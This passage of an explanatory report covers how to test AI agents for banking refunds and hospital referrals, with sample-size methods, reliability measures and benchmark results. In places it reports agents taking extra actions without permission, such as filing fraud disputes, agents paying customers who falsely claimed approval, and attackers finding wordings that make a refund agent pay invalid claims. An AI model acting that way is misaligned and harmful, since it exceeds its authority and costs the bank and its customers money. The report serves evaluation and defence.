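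The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised to the employees. A spokesperson said the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*. That statement doesn't mention call volumes, but the Finance Sector Union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The Nightly, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

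The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because the bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more. To find out, the bank would have needed a comparison group, such as a random share of callers sent straight to a person.

The effect was also hard to detect because it was small. Microsoft, which supplies the bank's customer service software, wrote in 2026 that the contact centre handled 50,000 phone calls a day. If the volume was similar in mid-2025, a reduction of 2,000 a week was less than 1% of calls, and normal weekly variation could easily hide it.

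It is also unclear how the bank got from 2,000 calls a week to 45 jobs. If an employee takes 30 calls a day, that is the work of about 13 people. The true saving was probably smaller, because the bank said it was automating simple queries so that staff could concentrate on complex ones, and simple calls are usually short. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it hasn't published the calculation.

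Public accounts describe a live service and mention no formal pilot, so this isn't a clear example of a pilot that failed to scale. But the bank made a similar mistake by treating a few weeks of results as a forecast and planning permanent staffing around it.

Commonwealth Bank went on to automate much more of its customer service. Microsoft reports that the bank's new platform handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. In May 2026 the platform resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations within the messaging channel. These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Microsoft doesn't explain in its account how it counts a customer who gives up and phones the next day. It isn't clear whether the 2025 voice bot was part of this platform.

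Commonwealth Bank also had unusual help building it. Its team spent three weeks at Microsoft's headquarters, and Microsoft then placed engineers from several product groups on site in Sydney. A smaller bank that bought the same software might not get the same results. The design also includes a useful precaution. Fraud disputes follow a fixed path instead of leaving the next step to a language model, which gives the system much less freedom than the refund agent has.

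In July 2026, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that an outsourcing company had since cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* reported that the bank's chief executive had written in May that smaller teams would do some of its work. The 2025 reversal therefore shows that the bank acted before it knew how much work the bot was replacing, not that AI can't replace this kind of work.

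### Cleveland Clinic's sepsis tool

Scaling reportedly went better at Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital system that expanded its use of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool in 2025. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI for leaders of academic medical centres, cites the clinic's own figures. The tool identified 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts, and its alerts came 5.7 hours before antibiotic treatment. The chapter credits careful local validation before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards.

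These impressive figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the older tools caught. Catching 46% more would mean about 58 of every 100 sepsis cases if the older tools caught 40, but about 88 if they caught 60. A weak older tool would make its replacement look good, just as slow manual work makes an agent look good. The 5.7-hour figure measures how early the alert came, not whether anyone gave antibiotics sooner because of it. The chapter reports a total of more than 760,000 patient encounters but doesn't make clear whether they all took place at the clinic.

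Even if the figures hold up, the tool's success would only partly carry over to agents. The tool is a predictive model, so before expanding its use, a hospital can test it on a full year of stored records, including night shifts, rare conditions and the sickest patients, rather than guess the case mix from a small trial. Stored referrals are less useful for testing the referral agent, because they can't show how patients would respond to it or how its bookings would fill the calendar.

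The clinic still had to solve some of the same problems, since an alert that works on two wards can fail on twenty if nurses ignore it. Local validation and monitoring are good explanations for its reported success, but one hospital system's account of its own project can't show how much each contributed.

### How many pilots fail?

Executives often hear that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

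The 95% figure covers only AI tools built for a specific business task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production, so most of the 95% never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four reached production. By comparison, nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose chatbots. The researchers counted a specialised tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is a demanding but subjective test.

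The sample was small and the organisations weren't chosen at random, so the one-in-four figure is a rough estimate. The figure also predates most of the agents that banks and hospitals are now considering.

A later survey by Applause, which sells software testing, found that many organisations had withdrawn AI features after release because of cost, performance or quality. QA Financial calls the share significant but gives no percentage, and Applause benefits when companies worry about quality. The reasons matter more than the total, because a bank that drops an agent over its cost has learned something different from a bank whose agent paid the wrong customers. Both count as failures in the total.

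In medicine, the failure of a promising tool to become part of routine care is usually called the "pilot trap". Tian, Zhao and colleagues argue in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* that the cause is often the hospital rather than the tool. A pilot can run on temporary money and one enthusiastic doctor, but routine use needs a permanent owner, reliable connections to the hospital's record systems and someone with authority over updates. In their view, many pilots end before the lack of these becomes serious enough for the hospital to fix.

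The evidence comes from 18 months at one large teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China. The hospital introduced AI to ask patients about their symptoms before a visit, support cancer case meetings, and estimate drug levels in the blood. It had to suspend one of these uses for a while because nobody had settled who could decide on model updates. Departments also used different medical terms, which made their data harder to combine. Both problems would be easy to miss in a trial on one ward.

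The symptom tool ran for more than 12 months in five outpatient departments and completed over 24,000 conversations with patients. Tian and colleagues present these figures as evidence of sustained use, not of better care. For a tool like the referral agent, a count of conversations wouldn't show how many urgent patients it had treated as routine. The study didn't compare this hospital with others where pilots stalled, so it can't show that this hospital's arrangements caused the tools to last. That explanation is still plausible, and it means we may learn as little about an agent's accuracy from a stalled pilot as from a successful one.

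### What a pilot would need in order to predict full use

A pilot can be more informative if the bank designs it around the conditions of full use. For the refund agent, the bank would need to:

- take disputes at random from everything that arrives, add extra hard ones, and report each kind separately
- send some disputes at random to staff who have the same records and fixed checks but no agent
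- use ordinary employees with ordinary workloads
- connect the agent to the live payment system, with a low daily limit on refunds
- keep the same version of the agent throughout the measured period, and record every time the vendor steps in
- decide in advance which results would end the project

The bank also has to count every dispute it gives the agent, including those that time out, because staff still have to deal with those customers. Suppose the agent times out on 25 of 500 disputes and succeeds on 452 of the rest. Its success rate is 95.2% if the vendor leaves out the timeouts, but 90.4% if the bank includes them.

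Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned trial of agents in model validation follows several of these rules. It would fix one model version and one task, and collect 24 outputs from 12 separately written groups of cases. Two validators would score the outputs without knowing which arrangement produced them. A missing output would count as finding none of the faults in its case. The trial would fail if fewer than 20 of the 24 outputs were structurally complete, or if the validators typically needed more than 30 minutes to judge one. These limits are proposals, and the trial is meant to show only whether such a comparison is practical.

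The same paper includes a formula for whether an agent is worth its cost. With $100,000 in fixed costs, $100 in other costs per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the agent has to save 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 of them, but only 14 hours if it does 50. Those are the hours saved after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. Much of that time can go uncounted in a pilot with free vendor engineers and enthusiastic volunteers.

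The bank would then expand in steps, perhaps from 5% of disputes to 20% and then to all of them, and compare the failure rate for each kind of dispute at each step. If failures on routine disputes doubled between 5% and 20%, a change in the mix of disputes couldn't be the reason, and the bank could look for a slow payment system or overworked staff before expanding further. This takes longer than a six-week trial, and the vendor may resist because it delays the sale. Expanding in steps can also miss errors too rare to appear in a few hundred disputes, which may be the ones the bank fears most.

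## How many tests would show that an agent behaves as specified?

The number of tests depends mostly on how low a failure rate the bank wants to show. If the refund agent handles 300 randomly chosen disputes without a failure, the bank can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of disputes. To be as confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 disputes without a failure. Both figures hold only if testers can recognise a failure, the test disputes resemble real ones, and nobody is trying to trick the agent.

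### What a test can check

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim that an agent is reliable means little without evidence, a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. The refund agent's specification defines what counts as failure. A program can check some requirements by reading the agent's log, but others need a person's judgement.

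| Requirement | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $500 | Whether any refund exceeds $500 | Nothing |
| Never refund the same payment twice | Whether the payment system shows two refunds | Whether two partial refunds count |
| Read the payment record, the merchant's reply and earlier disputes | Whether the agent opened all three before it ended the case | Whether it took account of them |
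| Write its reason in the case file | Whether the file contains a reason | Whether the reason supports the decision |
| Hand over cases with signs of a stolen identity | Whether it handed over every case with a listed sign | Which signs belong on the list |
| Treat the customer fairly | Nothing, until someone defines "fairly" | Everything |

The last requirement isn't in the specification, although the bank would surely want it. A test can check only what someone has written down. The bank could add a rule that customers with the same evidence must get the same decision, however well they write English. A tester could then submit 200 disputes twice, once in fluent English and once in broken English, and compare the decisions. The agent could pass this test and still be unfair in other ways, such as by demanding needless paperwork from everyone over 70.

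As with the $180 refund, testers need to check more than the final result. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which agents reached the correct result through flawed procedures, and Pan and colleagues would count such runs as failures. They would count a run as a success if the agent passed the case to a person because it lacked information. The bank needs a limit on such handovers, or an agent that hands over every dispute would get a perfect score.

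When a requirement needs judgement, testers can have people or a second language model decide whether the agent met it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for violations of listed rules, such as exposing personal data. They weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

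### A million combinations

Suppose the bank describes each dispute by ten conditions, such as the type of dispute, the state of the payment and the kind of account, and each condition has four possible values. The payment, for example, might be pending, settled, reversed or partly refunded. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about two years. Those tests would still not cover the different words customers could use to describe the same situation.

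Software testers often deal with this problem through pairwise testing. They choose a small set of tests in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. The table shows how this works for three conditions with two values each.

| Test | Account | Merchant's reply | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single | Received | Settled |
| 2 | Single | Missing | Pending |
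| 3 | Joint | Received | Pending |
| 4 | Joint | Missing | Settled |

These four tests cover every pair of conditions without running all eight combinations. They never combine a joint account, a missing reply and a pending payment, so an agent that pays twice only in that situation will pass all four. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use the same layout for software that must run on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols.

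The saving is much larger with ten conditions. There are 45 pairs of conditions and 16 combinations of values for each pair, so the tests have to cover 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen should be enough. *SeqTG* (2026) compares two common tools for generating such tests and finds that covering the final 10% of pairs takes about 40% of the tests. A bank that skipped those tests would leave 72 of its 720 pairs uncovered.

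The case for testing pairs of conditions comes from research by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions cause most software failures, and that combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance. It has not seen a failure that required more than six conditions.

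The number of tests rises quickly at that level. By NIST's formula, the refund agent's ten conditions have 53,760 four-way combinations and 860,160 six-way combinations. The bank would need at least 256 tests to cover the four-way combinations and at least 4,096 to cover the six-way ones, still far fewer than a million.

This method is less reliable for agents, for two reasons. Ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same inputs, so one test per combination is often enough, but an agent's results can vary between runs. If the refund agent fails on 20% of runs when a joint account has a pending payment, a single test of that pair has an 80% chance of passing, and the bank would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The agent may also fail because of something nobody listed as a condition, such as an odd phrase in the customer's third message. NIST's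 research covered conventional software, so it can't show whether agents' failures also come from just a few conditions.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If the tests are a random sample of real disputes, the bank can use the results to limit the agent's overall failure rate. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

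(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the bank's 2,000 disputes a week, or 104,000 a year.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,040 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 104 |
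| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 300 clean runs, the bank can't tell whether the agent would never fail or would fail 1,000 times a year, because the bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that work on computer networks, uses the same rule and concludes that a few hundred runs in each setting are needed to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

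For the referral agent, the hospital should count urgent referrals separately. Suppose it receives 500 referrals a week, 5% of them urgent. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 urgent ones. If the agent flags all 15, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 18%, which could mean 235 missed urgent referrals a year. If the hospital instead tests 300 urgent referrals and the agent flags them all, the bound falls to 1%, or 13 missed urgent referrals a year.

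These calculations fail if the runs aren't independent. A tester could reach 300 runs by putting 30 disputes through the agent ten times each. If failures depend mainly on the dispute, the bank has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 1%. The bound also rises if the checker misses failures. If it catches only half of them, 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

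The bank should also fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checking. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it got 300 clean runs in a row and ignore the earlier failures, and even an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce such a streak. If the bank changes the agent after a failure, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

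*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides such a method for a related problem. Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they may care most about the kinds they haven't seen. The method calculates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check the bound after every run and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee.

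Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. At 95% confidence, it took an average of 3,045 sessions just to show that the probability of a new kind was below 10%. The true probability started at only about 15% and fell slowly, so it stayed close to the target, where the method takes longest. An agent with fewer kinds of failure might need far fewer sessions.

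### Repeated attempts and long tasks

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handles the same dispute the same way each time. Testers can measure this with pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every dispute and its attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

An agent with the same average can have a much higher pass^8. Suppose it always succeeds on half of the disputes and succeeds 80% of the time on the others. The average is still 90%, but pass^8 is now:

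0.5 × 1^8 + 0.5 × 0.8^8 = 58%

Testers therefore can't calculate pass^8 from the average alone. They have to run the agent on the same disputes repeatedly, which also shows which disputes it fails on. In this example, the bank could send the unreliable half to staff if it could recognise those disputes in advance.

The bank handles each real dispute only once, so it needs the average to forecast its total errors. It needs pass^8 to judge whether two customers with the same case would get the same answer. Eight successes on one dispute prove fairly little about that dispute, since the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs.)

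A similar calculation shows why long tasks are hard. If an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 0.99^50, or about 61%, of its tasks. To complete 95%, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right.

Real agents often depart from these assumptions. An agent may notice that it has opened the wrong account and go back. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step is 99.5%, and it completes 78% of its tasks. Mistakes may also cluster in difficult cases. If the agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right in the other half, it still averages 99% per step but completes 68% of its tasks. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because an agent could carry out 50 individually reasonable steps and still refuse a valid claim.

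Testers should therefore run whole tasks instead of multiplying the success rates of steps. Multiplying can also mislead when a bank uses a second agent to check the first. If each misses 5% of bad refunds and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. But if both use the same language model and make the same mistakes, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that failures are independent, and cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together.

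### Why old records can't replay an agent

A bank can't easily get 30,000 test cases from its years of dispute records. Unlike a credit score, an agent affects what happens next, and the records contain only the consequences of what staff did.

Suppose an employee asked a shop for its delivery receipt, and the shop sent it four days later. The refund agent might instead ask the customer for a photo of the parcel. The file can't show what the customer would have sent, whether she would have given up, or what the agent would have done with the photo. If the tester gives the agent the shop's receipt anyway, the agent receives a document it didn't ask for.

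*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly records become invalid for coding agents. The experiment stopped an agent about 30% of the way through a task, rebuilt the same computer environment and let a different language model continue. Only 3% to 8% of the later situations in the original record still applied, depending on which model took over. When the same model continued, the figures were 27% and 74%, so some of the mismatch came from randomness rather than the change of model.

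Gonuguntla also used old records to predict whether each switch would lead to a correct solution. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where a success was predicted or happened. The study was small, and its two models solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a good refund agent. The basic problem would remain, and it may be worse in a bank, where customers and merchants also react to what the agent does.

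Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old records that resemble what the new agent would do. If the agent is twice as likely as staff to take the action recorded at a given step, the record counts double. After 20 such steps, it counts more than a million times (2^20), so a single record can dominate the result. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) say in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that this growth makes the method impractical for tasks with many turns. Weighting also can't help with actions that staff never took, because there are no records of them to weight.

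Old records are still useful as starting points for tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the beginning of a past conversation and has a new model write only the next reply. The resulting forecasts of how often the model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, though one was 21 times too low. A bank could use the same approach to test the refund agent's first decision in each old dispute. To test its later decisions, a person or program has to play the customer, the merchant and the payment system.

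### Getting more from fewer tests

Simulators can play those parts. OpenAI used a language model to imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. The imitation improved when the model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another language model distinguished the real sessions from the simulated ones correctly only about half the time.

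A simulator lets the refund agent make thousands of mistakes without issuing real refunds. But a simulation can look realistic and still get an important detail wrong. If the simulated payment system always confirms a refund at once, no number of runs will show what happens after a timeout. Small errors can also build up over a long task, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of tests by dividing the disputes into groups and testing each group separately. Suppose 1% of disputes, or 1,040 a year, involve a stolen identity. A random sample would need about 30,000 disputes to include 300 of them. If the bank selects 300 directly and the agent handles them all correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 1%, or about 10 errors a year.

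Because the bank has tested so many unusual cases, it has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of real disputes, as in the forecast from the pilot. Li and colleagues include a similar correction in their method. The correction works only if the bank knows how common each group is. Stratified sampling also can't reveal failures in a group that nobody thought to create.

The bank can also concentrate its testing on the failures that would do the most damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calculates an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far it spreads. For example, a $40 mistake in 1 of every 100 disputes costs an average of 40 cents per dispute. If 1 dispute in 100,000 causes the agent to wrongly refund $500 to each of 5,000 accounts, the average cost is $25 per dispute.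 The rarer failure deserves far more testing, even though a random sample of disputes would almost never include it.

Testers can look for such failures by creating the conditions that might cause them. If the payment system times out once in 1,000 refunds, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary refunds to see 300 timeouts, but they could instead force a timeout in every test. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, which can also involve corrupting data or changing a tool's format. Forcing timeouts shows what the agent does after one, but the bank still needs its own records to know how often they happen.

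A set of tests that is good at finding failures may be poor at estimating how common they are. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats these as separate goals when it compares ways of choosing tests from ten agent benchmarks. The bank may need a deliberately difficult set for finding faults to fix and a random or properly weighted set for estimating the failure rate.

Automatic checks make scoring faster. If an employee took five minutes to read each log, 30,000 runs would require 2,500 hours. A program could check every refund's amount, account and payment number almost instantly. If the bank also uses the program to block any live refund above $500, it only has to show that this much simpler program enforces the limit, not that the agent stays within it. In both testing and live use, the program would still miss a correctly formatted $180 refund to someone who was lying.

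A language model can check requirements that need judgement, but people have to correct for its mistakes. In one version of their test, Li and colleagues combined a language model's labels with occasional reliable ones. This reduced the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. The method is worthwhile for a bank if running the agent costs much less than having an expert read its log.

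The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to give the agent less to do. The bank could fix four of the ten conditions, for instance by accepting only disputes in English about settled payments, and allow two values for each of the other six. That leaves 64 combinations instead of 1,048,576, and testing each one 300 times would take 19,200 runs. Staff would have to handle everything else, and the bank would also need to test the filter that decides which disputes the agent receives. If the filter mistakes a joint account for a single one, the agent will handle a kind of dispute that the bank didn't test.

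### Rare disasters and hostile inputs

None of these methods can rule out every rare and severe failure. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. Stratified sampling helps if testers know which conditions make the failure more likely. If they don't, they can learn very little about it from a clean result. Li and colleagues add that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could cause unlimited harm.

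Aviation has the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would require three billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also model how their systems can fail. A bank can do this for its payment software and for the checks around the agent, but a language model's choices are much harder to analyse this way.

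Nagaraj and Lee argue that the institution has to prevent actions that cause irreversible harm, because detecting them afterwards is too late. Their proof assumes that no reviewer can intercept the action first. The argument may not apply to most card refunds, which the bank can often recover, but it could apply when the referral agent books in an urgent patient as routine.

The rule of three assumes that test cases come from the same source as real ones, which isn't true when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose one wording in a million makes the refund agent pay an invalid claim. The agent would almost certainly pass 30,000 random tests, but a fraudster who finds the wording can use it in every claim and sell it to others. The failure rate on those claims could be close to 100%.

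Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures cover only natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks. The bank can hire people to attack the agent, then fix any weaknesses they find. If they find none in two weeks, the bank has learned that a successful attack probably takes more time or skill than they had, but it can't calculate from that how many fraudulent refunds to expect per year.

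## How reliable are agents when they are measured?

In published tests, agents still fail more often than most banks or hospitals would probably accept. In December 2026, the best models completed about half of the tasks in a demanding test of banking customer service. Agents also give different results when they repeat the same task, and their consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. There is much less evidence from live work, especially about patient outcomes.

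### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries approach reliability. They found four shared concerns and used them to develop 12 measures of how reliable agents are.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | It refuses the $180 claim on Monday and pays it on Tuesday |
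| Robustness | Whether it still works when conditions change slightly | The payment system renames a field |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | It reports 95% confidence in a refund it should have refused |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does | It refunds the wrong amount |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) tests customer service and uses a language model to simulate the customer. They used 26 of its airline tasks, which include changing bookings and issuing refunds, and dropped 24 others because earlier work had found errors in them.

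Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and altered field names and data formats. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

### How to read a consistency score

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks.

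| Success rate on a task | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 0% | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The score can also fall as an agent improves, dropping from 0.64 to 0 if its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%.

The score is most useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy. Suppose two refund agents each handle 60% of disputes correctly. The first always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every dispute, so it scores 0.04. If staff can recognise the disputes that the first agent gets wrong, the bank can avoid giving it those, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it could fail on any dispute.

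Testing agents only five times per task makes them look slightly more consistent than they are. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its expected consistency score is 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and often split four to one or five to none by chance. With 20 attempts, the expected score falls to 0.05. An earlier preprint of the study misstated the calculation, so a bank that wants to use the measure should take the formula from the final version.

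### What improved and what didn't

Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Outcome consistency remained low for every model. The agents usually took similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. That may be harmless when an agent is looking up two records, but the refund agent breaks its specification if it pays before reading the merchant's reply. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do a task.

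Most models coped well with failed tools and renamed fields, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. An agent might recover from a timeout but respond differently to "my parcel never came" and "I haven't received my order". A bank can't standardise how customers write the way it can standardise its own systems.

The results on predictability were mixed. An agent's confidence, like a sepsis score, needs both calibration and discrimination. Newer models are better calibrated, but a well-calibrated agent could report 80% confidence in every dispute and get 80% of them right, which wouldn't help staff choose which disputes to check. That requires discrimination, which generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

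Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer of the rules in τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

These findings come from a narrow set of tests. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the accuracy figure by almost four percentage points. The researchers also used one agent design per benchmark, so a better design might score higher. But they turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, so agents running on ordinary settings could be less consistent than these results suggest.

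### Banking: half the tasks on a hard test

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark in the τ-bench family, comes closer to the work of a bank. It gives agents 97 customer service tasks at an invented bank with 698 policy and product documents. The agent has to search these documents for the relevant rules and even for some of its tools. A typical task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. The agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

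In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent must resolve the dispute first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark came out. The table combines the launch results with later ones from *τ-knowledge*, a progress report by Sierra, which developed the benchmark, and from Artificial Analysis' independent *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The last column, pass^4, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all four attempts.

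| Date of score | Best model | Source | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Sierra | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Some months later | GPT-5.5 | Sierra | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| 1 December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | – |

The 9.3% is for the setup with the best single-attempt score. Another setup of the same model reached 13.4% in March. The testers also gave the models different search tools, so some of the rise may come from the tools rather than from better models.

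The last column is more encouraging than the study of 15 models. In March, if GPT-5.2 passed a task once, it had a 36% chance of passing three more times (9.3 divided by 25.5). For GPT-5.5, the chance was 55%. Repeated success therefore improved faster than single success. Even so, a bank that saw GPT-5.5 pass one of these tasks would have only slightly better than even odds of seeing it pass three more times.

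Finding the right policy is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score in March was still only 39.7%. They used language models to sort the failures into types, so the shares are rough:

- about 23% involved poor searches or unjustified assumptions, such as taking a question about "accounts" to mean credit cards
- about 14.5% involved products whose terms affect each other
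- about 5% involved doing things in the wrong order
- about 4% involved believing the customer without checking

The last group is small but could be the most expensive for a bank. In one task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all of her disputes and asks for the money, and many agents paid her. A fraudster could make that claim every day, though an honest customer rarely would.

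Sierra describes another common failure, in which an agent does everything the customer asked and then takes an extra action. For example, it might order a replacement card and also file a fraud dispute without permission.

A bank's own agent could do better or worse than 51%. The benchmark is designed to be hard, and leading models regularly pass more than 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecoms versions. The refund agent also has a narrower job and could have all of its rules in its instructions. But the simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, because their expertise doesn't vary much and they write more clearly than many people do.

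Two newer tests measure behaviour that a count of completed requests would miss. *CXBench* (2026) links banking tasks, such as one about an unauthorised debit, to legal requirements, and can check whether the agent got a customer's explicit confirmation before acting. In *FraudBench* (2026), a simulated caller tries to get the agent to do something unsafe, and the right response may be to refuse, call in a person or leave a fraud control in place. An agent built to satisfy customers could do well on *τ-Knowledge* and badly on these tests, so the bank should look at both kinds of result.

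### Hospitals: simulated patient records

MedAgentBench is the best-known test of agents that work with patient records. According to *Medmarks* (2026), two internal medicine doctors wrote its 300 tasks, which use the anonymised records of 100 Stanford patients. An agent might have to look up a laboratory result, decide whether the patient needs potassium and order the right dose, all within eight rounds of requests to the record system. *ClinEnv* (2026) explains that the test scores the state of the records after the agent has acted.

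The 300 tasks come from only 10 templates, as *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an agent can order potassium correctly for one patient, it can probably do so in most of the other tasks from that template, but this shows little about whether it can handle a referral.

The second version of MedAgentBench adds a memory that gives the agent a new instruction after each failure. This could be a sensible way to improve an agent in a hospital, but if the agent learns from one task about potassium and is then tested on another, its score partly reflects practice on the test. A hospital comparing two agents' scores should ask whether both had this memory.

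Newer benchmarks cover more of the work. *PhysicianBench* uses longer tasks in a similar record system, and *HealthAgentBench* (2026) makes agents work with several kinds of raw patient data. *HealthAgentBench* also describes HealthAdminBench, which tests agents on administrative work and is probably the closest match to the referral agent's booking work. The hospital would still need to test whether the agent recognises urgent referrals by the hospital's own criteria.

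In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) cite results for more specialised agents. DeepRare, which diagnoses rare diseases, was right for 70.6% of 3,604 patients. A cancer agent reached 87.5% accuracy, but on only 20 patient cases. SuFIA, which turns a surgeon's spoken commands into robot movements, handed over a needle successfully in 90% of attempts in the main simulated tests, but in only 50% in physical trials. The physical trials were preliminary, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on simulation alone.

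*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, finds that most studies of medical AI agents rely on public datasets, past records, simulations or limited expert review.

### Evidence from live work

To find out how well researchers had studied agents in clinical practice, Xu, Ko and Kvedar searched medical databases, company announcements and other sources up to October 2025. Their evidence map lists 29 agents and grades the evidence for each.

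| Best evidence available | Number of agents |
|---|---|
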